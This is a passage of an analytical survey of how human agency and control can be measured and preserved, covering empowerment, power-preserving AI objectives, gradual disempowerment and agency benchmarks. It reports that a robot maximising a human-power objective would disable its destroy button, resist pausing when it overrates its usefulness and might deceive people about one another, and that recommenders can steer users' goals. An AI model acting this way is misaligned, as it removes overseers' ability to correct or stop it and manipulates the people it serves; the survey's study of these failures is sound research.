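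Finally, the agent may be unable to change its goals. A tourist driving to the airport meets heavy traffic but refuses to leave his planned route. He misses his flight and loses his holiday, which he could have saved by giving up the much less important goal of keeping to that route.

Changing goals can also be a failure. Chin and colleagues give the example of someone who watches extremist videos, gradually adopts new goals, and leaves his job to join an extremist group. They count a change as a failure if the new goals are unattainable or threaten the person's higher-level goals. This criterion works as long as the higher-level goals stay the same. If the videos changed those too, the new goals would be consistent with each other, and the change might not count as a failure.

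### Feeling in control

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people often wouldn't notice if someone else were changing their goals, because feeling in control is different from being in control.

Psychologists call the feeling of causing a result the "sense of agency". On one prominent theory, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what the person then senses. If they match, she feels that she caused the result. On another theory, she compares the result with her conscious intention. From either comparison she can learn whether she got what she intended, but not why she intended it.

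Much of this evidence concerns simple movements and choices, often within about a second. Mitelut and colleagues apply it to AI systems that might reshape people's goals over years. The experiments can't show how often such systems would succeed, but they are a reason not to treat people's confidence that they are in control as proof of it.

Mitelut and colleagues also worry about prediction, asking whether people would still have causal agency if machines could predict most of their actions. In some brain-scanning studies, simple programs predicted, several seconds ahead and better than chance, which hand a person would use to press a button. But prediction alone doesn't take control away. A waiter doesn't control a regular customer's dinner just because he knows she will order the fish, but he gains some control if he can use that knowledge to change her order.

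### Scoring a person's future goals

Much research on AI safety aims at intent alignment, or building AI systems that do what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this isn't enough if an AI system can also change what people intend, because simple wishes may be easier to satisfy than complicated ones. They want AI systems to separately score how their actions affect people's future goals.

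Their model starts with the goals available to a person at time t, counting only goals that promote her well-being. Her total agency is

F(t) = Σ f(gᵢ, t),

where f scores each goal gᵢ by how much it contributes to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. When the AI takes an action, the model updates every score and adds them up again to get F(t + 1).

A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal make up for the complete loss of another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore replace it with

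K′ = Σ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ, t + 1),

where Uᵢ is 1 if the goal's score has stayed the same or risen, and a penalty factor ζᵢ if it has fallen. For several people, the sum covers everyone's goals. The AI then chooses the action with the highest total of K′ and the approval it expects from the human.

The penalty doesn't work as intended when a goal disappears altogether. Suppose a person on the island has two goals, tending the garden and repairing the hut, and each scores 5. A robot's plan would raise the garden's score to 12 and reduce the hut's to 0. The plain sum would rise from 10 to 12, and the penalty should prevent this kind of trade. But ζ multiplies the hut's new score of 0, so the penalty is 0 and K′ is also 12. If the robot instead damaged the hut, reducing its score to 1, a ζ of −10 would bring K′ down to 2, so the robot would do better by destroying the hut.

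A simple fix is to subtract a multiple of the loss from the score. With a multiple of 2, destroying the hut scores 12 − 10 = 2 and damaging it scores 13 − 8 = 5, both lower than the 10 for leaving everything alone. Relative reachability is similar, since its gains can't cancel losses.

Working out f is the bigger difficulty. Mitelut and colleagues accept that calculating an action's effects on everyone's future goals may be intractable. They suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. That would detect imprisonment and slavery, but probably not a gradual change in what someone wants.

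### A recommender that changes what it learns

Mitelut and colleagues then simulate a gradual change of this kind. The "person" is a program that repeatedly chooses among four options, and the AI learns which options are worth most to it.

In the first simulation, the AI only watches. The four options give rewards of 1, 4, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 on average. The person chooses at random 10,000 times. After each choice, the AI moves its estimate of that option's value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Over ten runs, the AI ranked the options first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time respectively. Its estimates swung more widely for options with rarer rewards. An AI can therefore develop favourites even when it sees the true rewards and the person has no favourites.

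The second simulation has no AI. Random outside influences raise or lower the value of each option, and the person chooses based on those values. After 10,000 steps, the person still chooses all four options about equally often.

The third simulation adds an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most. Each recommendation raises that option's value to the person by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Over 10,000 steps, one option crowded out the other three. The person also collected much more reward than without the AI, because the favoured option had become so valuable.

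Such a small nudge can matter if it is repeated in the same direction. If each random push moves a value up or down by 1, most of the pushes cancel out, and 10,000 of them typically leave the value roughly 100 from where it started. If 10,000 nudges of 0.005 all go the same way, they add up to 50. The nudges tend to go the same way because the AI favours whatever it has already made more valuable.

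Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. An AI that was given only the person's original values, and never updated them, still narrowed the choices, though less. A fixed limit on how far the AI could reduce an option's value preserved the choices, but they call this result trivial.

The simulations show that an honest AI with no hidden aims can narrow what someone wants, provided its recommendations affect the person's values. They don't show that real recommenders have this effect, because the effect was built into the program. They are also far from enough to support the paper's stronger claim that AI systems aligned with human intent will converge on removing human agency.

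The simulated person also may not have lost any agency. All four options remained available throughout, and someone who tries four restaurants and settles on one hasn't necessarily lost control over where she eats. If the simulated person's case is different, it must be because of how that person came to prefer one option.

### When someone else chooses the goals

Suppose a woman lives in the hub, and each night a hypnotist decides whether she will want to spend the next day in the hut or the garden. She wakes up with that wish and always fulfils it. She feels entirely in control, although the hypnotist chose all her goals.

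The external measures don't detect this because they depend on what would happen if she chose differently, and the hypnotist has changed only what she will choose. Her position is in the viability kernel. She can still take the same three actions with the same results, so her one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits and her POWER is 4/5, the same as for anyone else in the hub. Relative reachability gives the hypnotist no penalty, because she can still reach every state she could reach before.

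An analyst could try to detect him by adding him to the model. If he picks the hut and the garden equally often, his choice carries 1 bit of information about where she will be. Her action adds 0 bits for an onlooker who already knows his choice. This seems to identify who is steering.

But by the same calculation, nobody would have control. Mitelut and colleagues stress that biology, childhood, culture and politics all influence human intentions, and that being open to persuasion is normal. If an onlooker knew enough about those influences to predict an ordinary woman's action, they would learn nothing from seeing it either. So if the hypnotised woman lacks control because her goals have an outside cause, everyone else lacks control too.

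A better answer uses the control loop. The hypnotist senses what the woman wants, compares it with what he wants her to want, and corrects any difference. If she learned that a storm was coming and decided to stay indoors, he could make her want to go to the garden anyway. Every goal has causes, but few goals are constantly corrected by another agent. Her hunger, for example, affects her goals but doesn't detect and reverse her changes of mind. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the hypnotist is the entity and she has become part of his system, much like the thermostat.

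This makes outside control a matter of degree. An advertisement that everyone sees exerts weak control, while a recommender that tracks one person's tastes and adjusts them towards a target exerts stronger control.

Parents and coaches also watch and correct what others want, so the loop can't be the full explanation. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, discusses a basketball coach who decides how a team will train, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. On the views Bales draws on, power can be illegitimate because its holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. The players can object or leave the team, whereas the hypnotist can remove a person's wish to object.

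The most difficult version is a hypnotist who acts only once, giving the woman a complete set of values that fit together and then leaving the island forever. She can now learn from experience and revise her goals, although she may never want to. It is hard to say how she differs from someone with an unusually thorough upbringing, though some people will say that her goals still aren't really hers because of where they came from. She can probably steer from now on, provided she really could revise her goals if she found a reason to. If the hypnotist also made them impossible to revise, she fails the first of the four requirements because she can't reset them.

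The case also raises a problem for proposals to protect human agency. Mitelut and colleagues concede in a footnote that AI systems that selected goals for people might be safer, and better for human well-being, than systems that pursue goals people choose. If so, people could be better off with less control, and an AI system trained to satisfy people's goals would have no reason to favor control over well-being.

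### Humanity's control over its future

The same questions arise for humanity, although it has no single mind to set its goals. Chin and colleagues count a loosely organised group as an entity if it can settle on goals through institutions, negotiation or shared practices. Humanity could therefore lose control because it can no longer agree on goals or because its institutions stop achieving them.

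Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how the second kind of loss could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. About 60% of United States GDP goes to labour, and workers spend much of what they earn on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content.

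If AI systems can do almost everything that people do, and more cheaply, that second reason disappears. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose business to those that don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In terms of the four requirements, institutions are the subsystems through which humanity pursues its goals, and their need for people has helped to keep them aligned with those goals.

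Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Relative disempowerment could easily go unnoticed, since growth figures would look excellent.

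Bales offers a different classification, of three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't do.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a good life, for example by obtaining food and shelter or forming relationships.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

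Relative disempowerment would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment would involve both. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and he concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, for which the case is still speculative. His conclusion doesn't settle how likely gradual disempowerment is, because that doesn't require a seizure of power.

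Humanity can also lose some control without AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts would no longer have the requisite variety to do their job, but no AI system would be running them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. It says that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle difficult problems so much better that humanity's effective control would increase. It also questions why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged.

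The first point is right about achieving goals. A company doesn't lose control of its deliveries by hiring a better driver, but it can still give the driver a new route or dismiss him. If humanity irreversibly handed over its decisions to an AI, it might achieve its present goals more reliably and still lose the ability to change them. Whether a handover reduces control therefore depends on whether humanity can reverse it, as well as on how good the AI's decisions are.

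Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the second point. People might try to use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. That would weaken the means of correcting the problem too. Noticing the problem might therefore not be enough, though this doesn't show that a response would fail. Nobody has measured whether these pressures would build faster than governments could act.

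*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, also generally assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption could be wrong if this loss of influence damaged things that AI progress depends on, such as stable supply chains and investment.

Something like the hypnotist's case could happen to a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment, for societies as well as AI systems, as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. They also expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over human culture and behaviour. If that influence made people want whatever the economy and the state already provided, society would count as better aligned by this definition. Bales mentions a similar possibility, in which AI systems influence civilisation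 indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer, and says that it isn't disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. People in such a society could still vote, and their votes would still count, but they might never want to vote for anything other than what they already had.

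## AI objectives that preserve human power

An AI system that can estimate how well people can steer their future can also be built to keep that estimate high. The agents whose steering matters are people, alone or in groups. The AI system acts on their behalf and is often called a robot in this literature.

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested this as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which order a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the proposal as a combination of three rules of thumb based on empowerment, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. Such a robot doesn't need a verbal definition of harm. If it locked someone in a room, her actions would make less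 difference to what happened next, so her empowerment would fall.

### Power as the number of attainable goals

People usually want control because they want to achieve things, but the formula for empowerment doesn't include goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) designs an objective that includes them. It starts with one person's chance of attaining one goal, then combines these chances across goals, people and time.

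A person attains a goal when the world enters one of the states that satisfy it. Her capability for a goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s, and otherwise γ × E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state, E averages over chance, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the world reaches a final state where the goal doesn't hold, C is 0. Capability is therefore the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a deduction for delay. The robot doesn't need to know which goal she has, but it does need a model of how she would act under each one. The average also covers what the robot and other people would do, so her capability falls if they tend to get in her way.

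Her power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of requirements:

- The names of the goals make no difference.
- Becoming more capable of attaining any goal increases power.
- A goal whose capability is the same in two states doesn't affect which state gives more power.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.
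- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which state gives more power.
- Powers in two unconnected situations add up.

Together these leave only the exponent ζ to be chosen, and it must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A person who can choose among k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

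Suppose a patient person who never makes mistakes lives on the island and has one possible goal for each of its ten states. The middle column below counts a goal as attained if she ever reaches that state. The right-hand column counts it only if she is in that state after exactly ten steps. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes the option that the right-hand column follows, where each course of events fulfils exactly one goal. Both columns use a ζ of 2 and ignore delay.

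| State | Ever reach the state | Be there after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and garden | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Raft | 2.00 | 0 |
| Ledge | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Lottery A and B | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Both wrecks | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cell | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a person on a wreck has more power than one in the cell, because she will pass through two states, the wreck and death, whatever she does. The right-hand column corrects this but ranks the lottery below death. A person in the lottery has a one in two chance of being in each room after ten steps, which gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, or −1 bit. A dead person is certain to be dead, which gives 0 bits. A robot that maximised this version would kill someone in the lottery rather than leave her there. The 2026 paper rules out negative scores by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal, but this again gives the person on the wreck more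 power than the one in the cell.

Both results arise because the formula counts outcomes that would happen anyway towards a person's power. Suppose a traveller is at home and could want to be at home, on the beach or in a museum. One bus takes her to the beach whether she likes it or not. Another goes wherever she asks, but turns up only half the time. The first gives her a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit and the second only log₂(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 0.58 bits, even though only the second lets her choose anything. Chin and colleagues avoid this mistake by excluding outcomes that would happen anyway from control.

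### People make mistakes

Empowerment assumes that a person always chooses the best option. Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead model a person who sometimes follows habit or social norms and otherwise tends to choose the better option. A parameter β sets how reliably she chooses the better option.

This gives one answer to the objection that people may want fewer choices. Suppose a robot offers a person a menu of k items, and she wants exactly one of them but may pick another by mistake. Heitzig and Potham show that her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). When β and ζ are both 2, the best menu has six items, she gets the one she wants about 60% of the time, and her power is 1.09 bits. A menu of twenty gives her only 0.65 bits, about the same as a menu of two, but a robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding items.

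The answer covers only people who want fewer choices because they make mistakes. As β rises and mistakes become rarer, the ideal menu grows without limit. But someone trying to give up smoking may want no cigarettes in the house, even though she would never light one by accident. The robot might still keep cigarettes away from her because illness would reduce her later power, but it would ignore her request.

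Human mistakes also give the robot a reason to check its instructions. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for either goal is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again whenever her answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.964. Asking her to confirm twice lowers it to 0.958, because the extra question causes more delay and restarts. Heitzig and Potham therefore predict that the robot will ask for confirmation once and then obey.

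Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot will make promises. In the 2025 model, the person plans as if the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out, so a binding promise, such as a correctly labelled button, improves her plans for many goals at once. They say they included this pessimism for the incentive it creates rather than for realism.

### Options that nobody values

The lamps in the cell showed that empowerment can reward control over trivial things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn this into a theorem about three quantities, all measured over a fixed number of steps:

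- Empowerment: the most influence the person could have on the course of events.
- Individual power: Heitzig and Potham's measure of how well she could attain her possible goals.
- Goal revelation: the number of bits an observer would learn, on average, about which goal she has by watching what happens.

People react to events, which makes their influence harder to measure. Suppose someone in the lottery always takes action 1 in room A and action 2 in room B. Over ten steps, her actions reveal nine of the coin tosses, so the ordinary mutual information between her actions and the rooms she visits is 9 bits. All 9 bits come from her reacting to the rooms, since her actions don't affect which rooms she visits.

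Directed information counts influence in only one direction:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Directed information measures, at each step t, how much her actions so far help an observer who already knows all the earlier states to predict the next one. In the lottery, her actions never help, so the directed information is 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information that any way of acting would produce, including ways that respond to events.

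They then prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment,

where the third quantity comes from the person's actual behaviour and B is a floor that rises with individual power. The last inequality holds because her actual behaviour is one of the ways of acting that empowerment considers. The one before it holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions.

The floor comes from a guessing game. An observer watches what happens and guesses that she wanted whichever goal she attained. If she usually attains her goals, the observer is usually right and has little uncertainty left. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into

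B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where N is the number of goals, e = 1 − 2^I/N is a limit on how often the guess is wrong, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If e is so high that the observer might as well guess at random, B is 0. The proof needs goals that are equally likely, that can't be attained together and that don't already hold at the start.

The measures agree most closely when people can reliably get what they want. As individual power approaches its maximum of log₂ N, so does B, and empowerment must be at least that high. In a deterministic one-step world, where the N possible outcomes are also the goals and a person can bring about any of them, all three measures equal log₂ N.

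A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any of her goals. Suppose she has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but gives her a board with seven switches, and she can flip one or none at each step. She has eight options per step, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her attain any one of the goals. Her empowerment is then only log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, because she can attain one of four goals at one of three times, or none. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and block her goals.

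Goal revelation has a different flaw, which is that it measures how much an observer learns about what a person wants, not whether she gets it. If a remote control opens the door or the window, as requested, 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, an observer learns 0.9 bits about what the person wants. If the two wires are then swapped, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants.

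The traveller's buses make me doubt that individual power is enough either. If her possible goals are the beach and the museum, the compulsory bus reveals nothing about her goal and the unreliable bus reveals half a bit, so goal revelation ranks the buses correctly, unlike individual power. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee is useful only when power is high, and for the compulsory bus it gives a floor of 0.

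Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step worlds, each with 50 states. In each state, a person had eight actions with uncertain effects on five outcomes, which were also her goals. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the worlds, compared with the 2% expected by chance. But these worlds contained no useless switches or swapped wires, so they are close to the best case for agreement between the two measures.

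For systems already in use, the paper offers a second floor that an operator could estimate from records. It needs the proportion of sessions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, p, and the proportion of all possible goals that an average session satisfies by any means, q. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If people succeed in 80% of sessions (p) and an average session satisfies two goals out of ten (q), the floor is 1.2 bits. Unlike individual power, this floor compares people's success with chance. But it can also be positive when people fail more often than chance, so the operator has to check that p is above q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, because that would corrupt the measurement.

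They disclose that Claude, an AI model, drafted the paper and carried out the derivations, and they take responsibility for both. The two examples of failure are easy to check by hand, but deciding who chooses the list of goals is harder. A designer who added the switch patterns to the list would make the useless board look valuable, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit any freedom to choose the list itself.

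### When helping one person disempowers another

A robot can give its user more control by taking it from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. Boxes and walls get in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. Its training rewards it only for the user's effective empowerment, which is the influence that the user's actual behaviour has on later states.

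Yang and colleagues say that the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective neither rewards nor penalizes harm to the bystander, so the assistant may push a box out of the user's corridor and into the bystander's doorway.

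With the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants weren't always worse, so the layouts alone don't explain these results. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander must lose overall if the assistant makes harmful trade-offs often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. That condition nearly restates the conclusion, so the experiments are more informative than the proof. The bystanders in the experiments never adapt to the assistant, though a real person might move the box back or complain.

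The obvious remedy is to count everyone. Heitzig and Potham combine the powers of all the people h into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where ξ sets how much the robot cares about inequality. Someone with little power contributes a large term to the sum, which lowers P, and someone with enormous power contributes almost nothing. Their requirements include treating everyone alike and counting a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement. Some losses to one person must also be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to outweigh.

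Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, her term rises to 1. The other person's term is always above 0, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls, however powerful the other person becomes.

But this protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. The robot can reduce one of them to 0 bits if it raises the other two above 2 bits each, because 1 + ¼ + ¼ is also 1.5. It would lock one person up so that two others could each choose among five things instead of two. Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit is protected against gains to k others, who start with 1 bit each, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In a world of eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. A person with 1 bit more power than someone else would then count for about eight billion times less,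 so the robot would ignore almost everyone except the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

The formula also has problems when the population changes. Every new person adds a positive term to the sum, so every birth lowers P. If the robot removed people from the sum when they died, it could raise P from 0 to 1 by killing one of the two people in the first example. The dead would therefore have to stay in the sum. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in large applications but don't try to solve them.

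### The future, and the robot's off-switch

The robot also has to compare power now with power later. Its long-term objective is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP(t)))^ρ],

where the sum covers all steps t from now on and E averages over the ways the future might go. The term 2^(−ηP(t)) is large whenever people as a whole have little power. A larger η therefore makes the robot more anxious to avoid periods of weakness, even if stronger periods follow. A larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty, and γᵣ sets how much the distant future counts.

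The robot favours actions with higher L but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some important aspects of power, and a robot that maximised L might sacrifice them.

They work out what this robot would do if it had a pause button and a destroy button. Each button gives a person some power, since stopping the robot is one of her possible goals. But she loses the robot's help for as long as it is paused, and forever if she destroys it. In most of the cases they analyse, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

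In one calculation, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits and γᵣ is 0.99. If there is a real risk that she would destroy the robot, it leaves its pause button enabled only when it expects her to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. She may keep pressing pause because she has noticed something wrong with the robot, but the robot treats frequent pressing as a reason to disable the button. The more help it believes it provides, the less willing it is to be paused, so a robot that overestimates its usefulness would be especially hard to stop.

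Heitzig and Potham also expect, without proof, that the robot would usually share resources equally and follow social norms that help people attain their goals. They think it might also deceive people about one another, because if everyone wrongly believed that everyone else would cooperate, they might all cooperate and attain more goals. The hypnotist in the hub exploited a similar weakness in the other measures. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for false beliefs about others. To stop people from depending on the robot too much, they suggest making it assume at every step that it might break down or turn against them. The 2026 paper doesn't test any of this and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

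### Training a coding assistant to leave decisions to people

Nobody can calculate L for a working programmer, but a much simpler idea has already changed how a language model behaves. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, noticed that coding assistants often begin with a useful suggestion and then carry on into decisions that the programmer wanted to make herself. Their method, Empower, teaches the assistant when to stop:

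1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each possible continuation is, given only the text before the cut.
3. Keep the longest stretch of the real continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch and then stop.

A predictable action adds little to a person's empowerment because it carries little information about the future. If anyone could guess the next line, the programmer gains almost no influence by typing it, so the assistant may as well type it for her. But an unpredictable action can also have little influence, as when a variable's name is hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. Empower therefore finds text that isn't worth a person's time, but doesn't check that the remaining decisions matter.

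The training data contained 4,138 competition problems, each with one solution attempted by another language model, Gemma-3-27B. The assistant therefore learned what is predictable for Gemma, not for human programmers. Gemma also played the programmer in the main test. It had up to 50 turns per problem, and at each turn it could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion and then add up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own.

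Ellis and colleagues report that Empower nearly tripled the simulated programmer's success rate on 554 new problems, with an average increase of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The fine-tuned baselines had learned from continuations of fixed or random length, so the result is good evidence that choosing where to stop matters, at least when the programmer is a language model similar to the one that wrote the training data. Empower also had a higher success rate than the baselines when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer.

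They then tested it on 18 people, who each spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with another assistant, without knowing which was which. The other assistant had no special training, but its suggestions were at most 20 tokens long.

| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
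| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). Although 61% also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). People seem to like an assistant that interrupts less, but that isn't evidence that they have more power. The comparison was also easier for Empower than the one in simulation, because the other assistant hadn't been trained on when to stop. Someone who leaves all the routine code to an assistant for years may forget how to write it, which a 15-minute session can't detect.

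### Do ordinary assistants support human agency?

Most people use assistants whose developers never trained them to preserve anyone's power. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of these assistants on six kinds of behaviour, using 500 invented user messages for each behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and selected the best ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

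| Behaviour | What the user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
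| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1%. They more often steered users away from unusual values the users held. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Scores for asking clarifying questions did improve. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, the newest models tested, scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older models scored under 10%. These three models date from mid-2025, so the scores don't describe today's assistants.

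Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, while an individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The automatic marks are therefore a reasonable summary of human opinion, but people disagree a great deal about which replies support agency.

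Some of that disagreement is justified. Suppose a woman has compared two jobs for a month, finds them equally good, and asks an assistant to pick one so that she can stop worrying. The benchmark deducts marks if it does. But she may be using the assistant as she would a coin toss, and she can ignore its answer. For someone who brings every decision to the same assistant and always obeys, the same reply could be one more step towards losing control. Sturgeon and colleagues test single replies, so they can't tell these two people apart, and they recommend studying longer conversations and repeated use.

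## Defining the states in which intentional control is intact

People who hand over their decisions one at a time may find it hard to say when they lost control. Identifying that point requires knowing which states leave an agent in control, both now and in the future. A set of states is steering-preserving if an agent in any of them can steer and can keep that ability. The agent may be a person, humanity or an AI system, because the definitions below depend only on the states, the actions and what the agent knows.

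### Measuring persistence and influence side by side

In a preprint, Tsiokos calculates the viability kernel of a simulated agent and then measures the agent's influence with "feasible empowerment". This is ordinary empowerment restricted to sequences of actions that the agent can complete with its starting resources.

The first two checks are for false positives. In one, only a single action is available, and empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps even though the system keeps moving. In the other, mistaking an outside schedule for the agent's choice gives 1 bit, when the correct value is 0.

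The main tests take place in a "ring-world", where the agent moves left or right around a circle of positions, suffers random damage and spends resources on repairs. In one test, the length of each move depends on a two-step clock, so going right and then left can end somewhere different from going left and then right. Over one step, the median empowerment of the viable states is 1.05 bits with or without the clock. Over two steps, the median is 1.66 bits with the clock and 1.12 without it.

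In another test, the agent becomes more skilful, meaning its moves go wrong less often. Its median two-step empowerment is 0.73 bits at the lowest of three skill levels, 1.00 bits at the middle level and 1.34 bits at the highest. The description of an agent's state should therefore include its skill, because an agent that forgets how to do things loses influence even if nothing around it changes.

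Tsiokos also varied the rate of damage and the resources each repair used. When repairs used too much for the amount of damage, no viable states remained and the agent's empowerment fell to 0. He sets empowerment to 0 by convention whenever the kernel is empty, so this result is not evidence that influence requires persistence.

The results also depend on the analyst's prior decisions about what counts as outside the agent, which actions exist and how far to look ahead. The method has two other weaknesses as a way to define lasting control. First, a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out adds to empowerment even if it takes the agent out of the survival kernel. Second, a median can hide large differences between states. On the island, three of the six states in the survival kernel have a one-step empowerment of 1.58 bits and the other three have 0, so none of them is at the median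 of 0.79 bits.

### Definitions that come close

Aircraft engineers face a practical version of this problem. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2020) defines the safe flight envelope as the states an aircraft can reach from steady flight and can return from to steady flight, each within a given recovery time. An aeroplane outside the envelope may still be in the air, but the pilot can't return it to steady flight within that time. *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) describes the same envelope as the region where safe controllability is assured, and questions whether staying within the traditional flight limits is enough to prevent a loss of control.

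If we treat the hub as the equivalent of steady flight and set the recovery time to one step, the island's envelope consists of the hub and the garden, which seems right. But if we treat the cell as the equivalent, the envelope contains only the cell. Pilots agree on what steady flight is, but people may disagree about which condition they would want to be able to return to.

Mathematicians who study control use a notion that needs no such starting point. Colonius, Santana and Setti (2022), in *Control Sets for Affine Systems, Spectral Properties and Projective Spaces*, define a control set by three conditions:

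- From every state in the set, the agent can stay in the set forever.
- From every state in the set, the agent can get as close as it likes to every other state in the set.
- No larger set meets the other two conditions.

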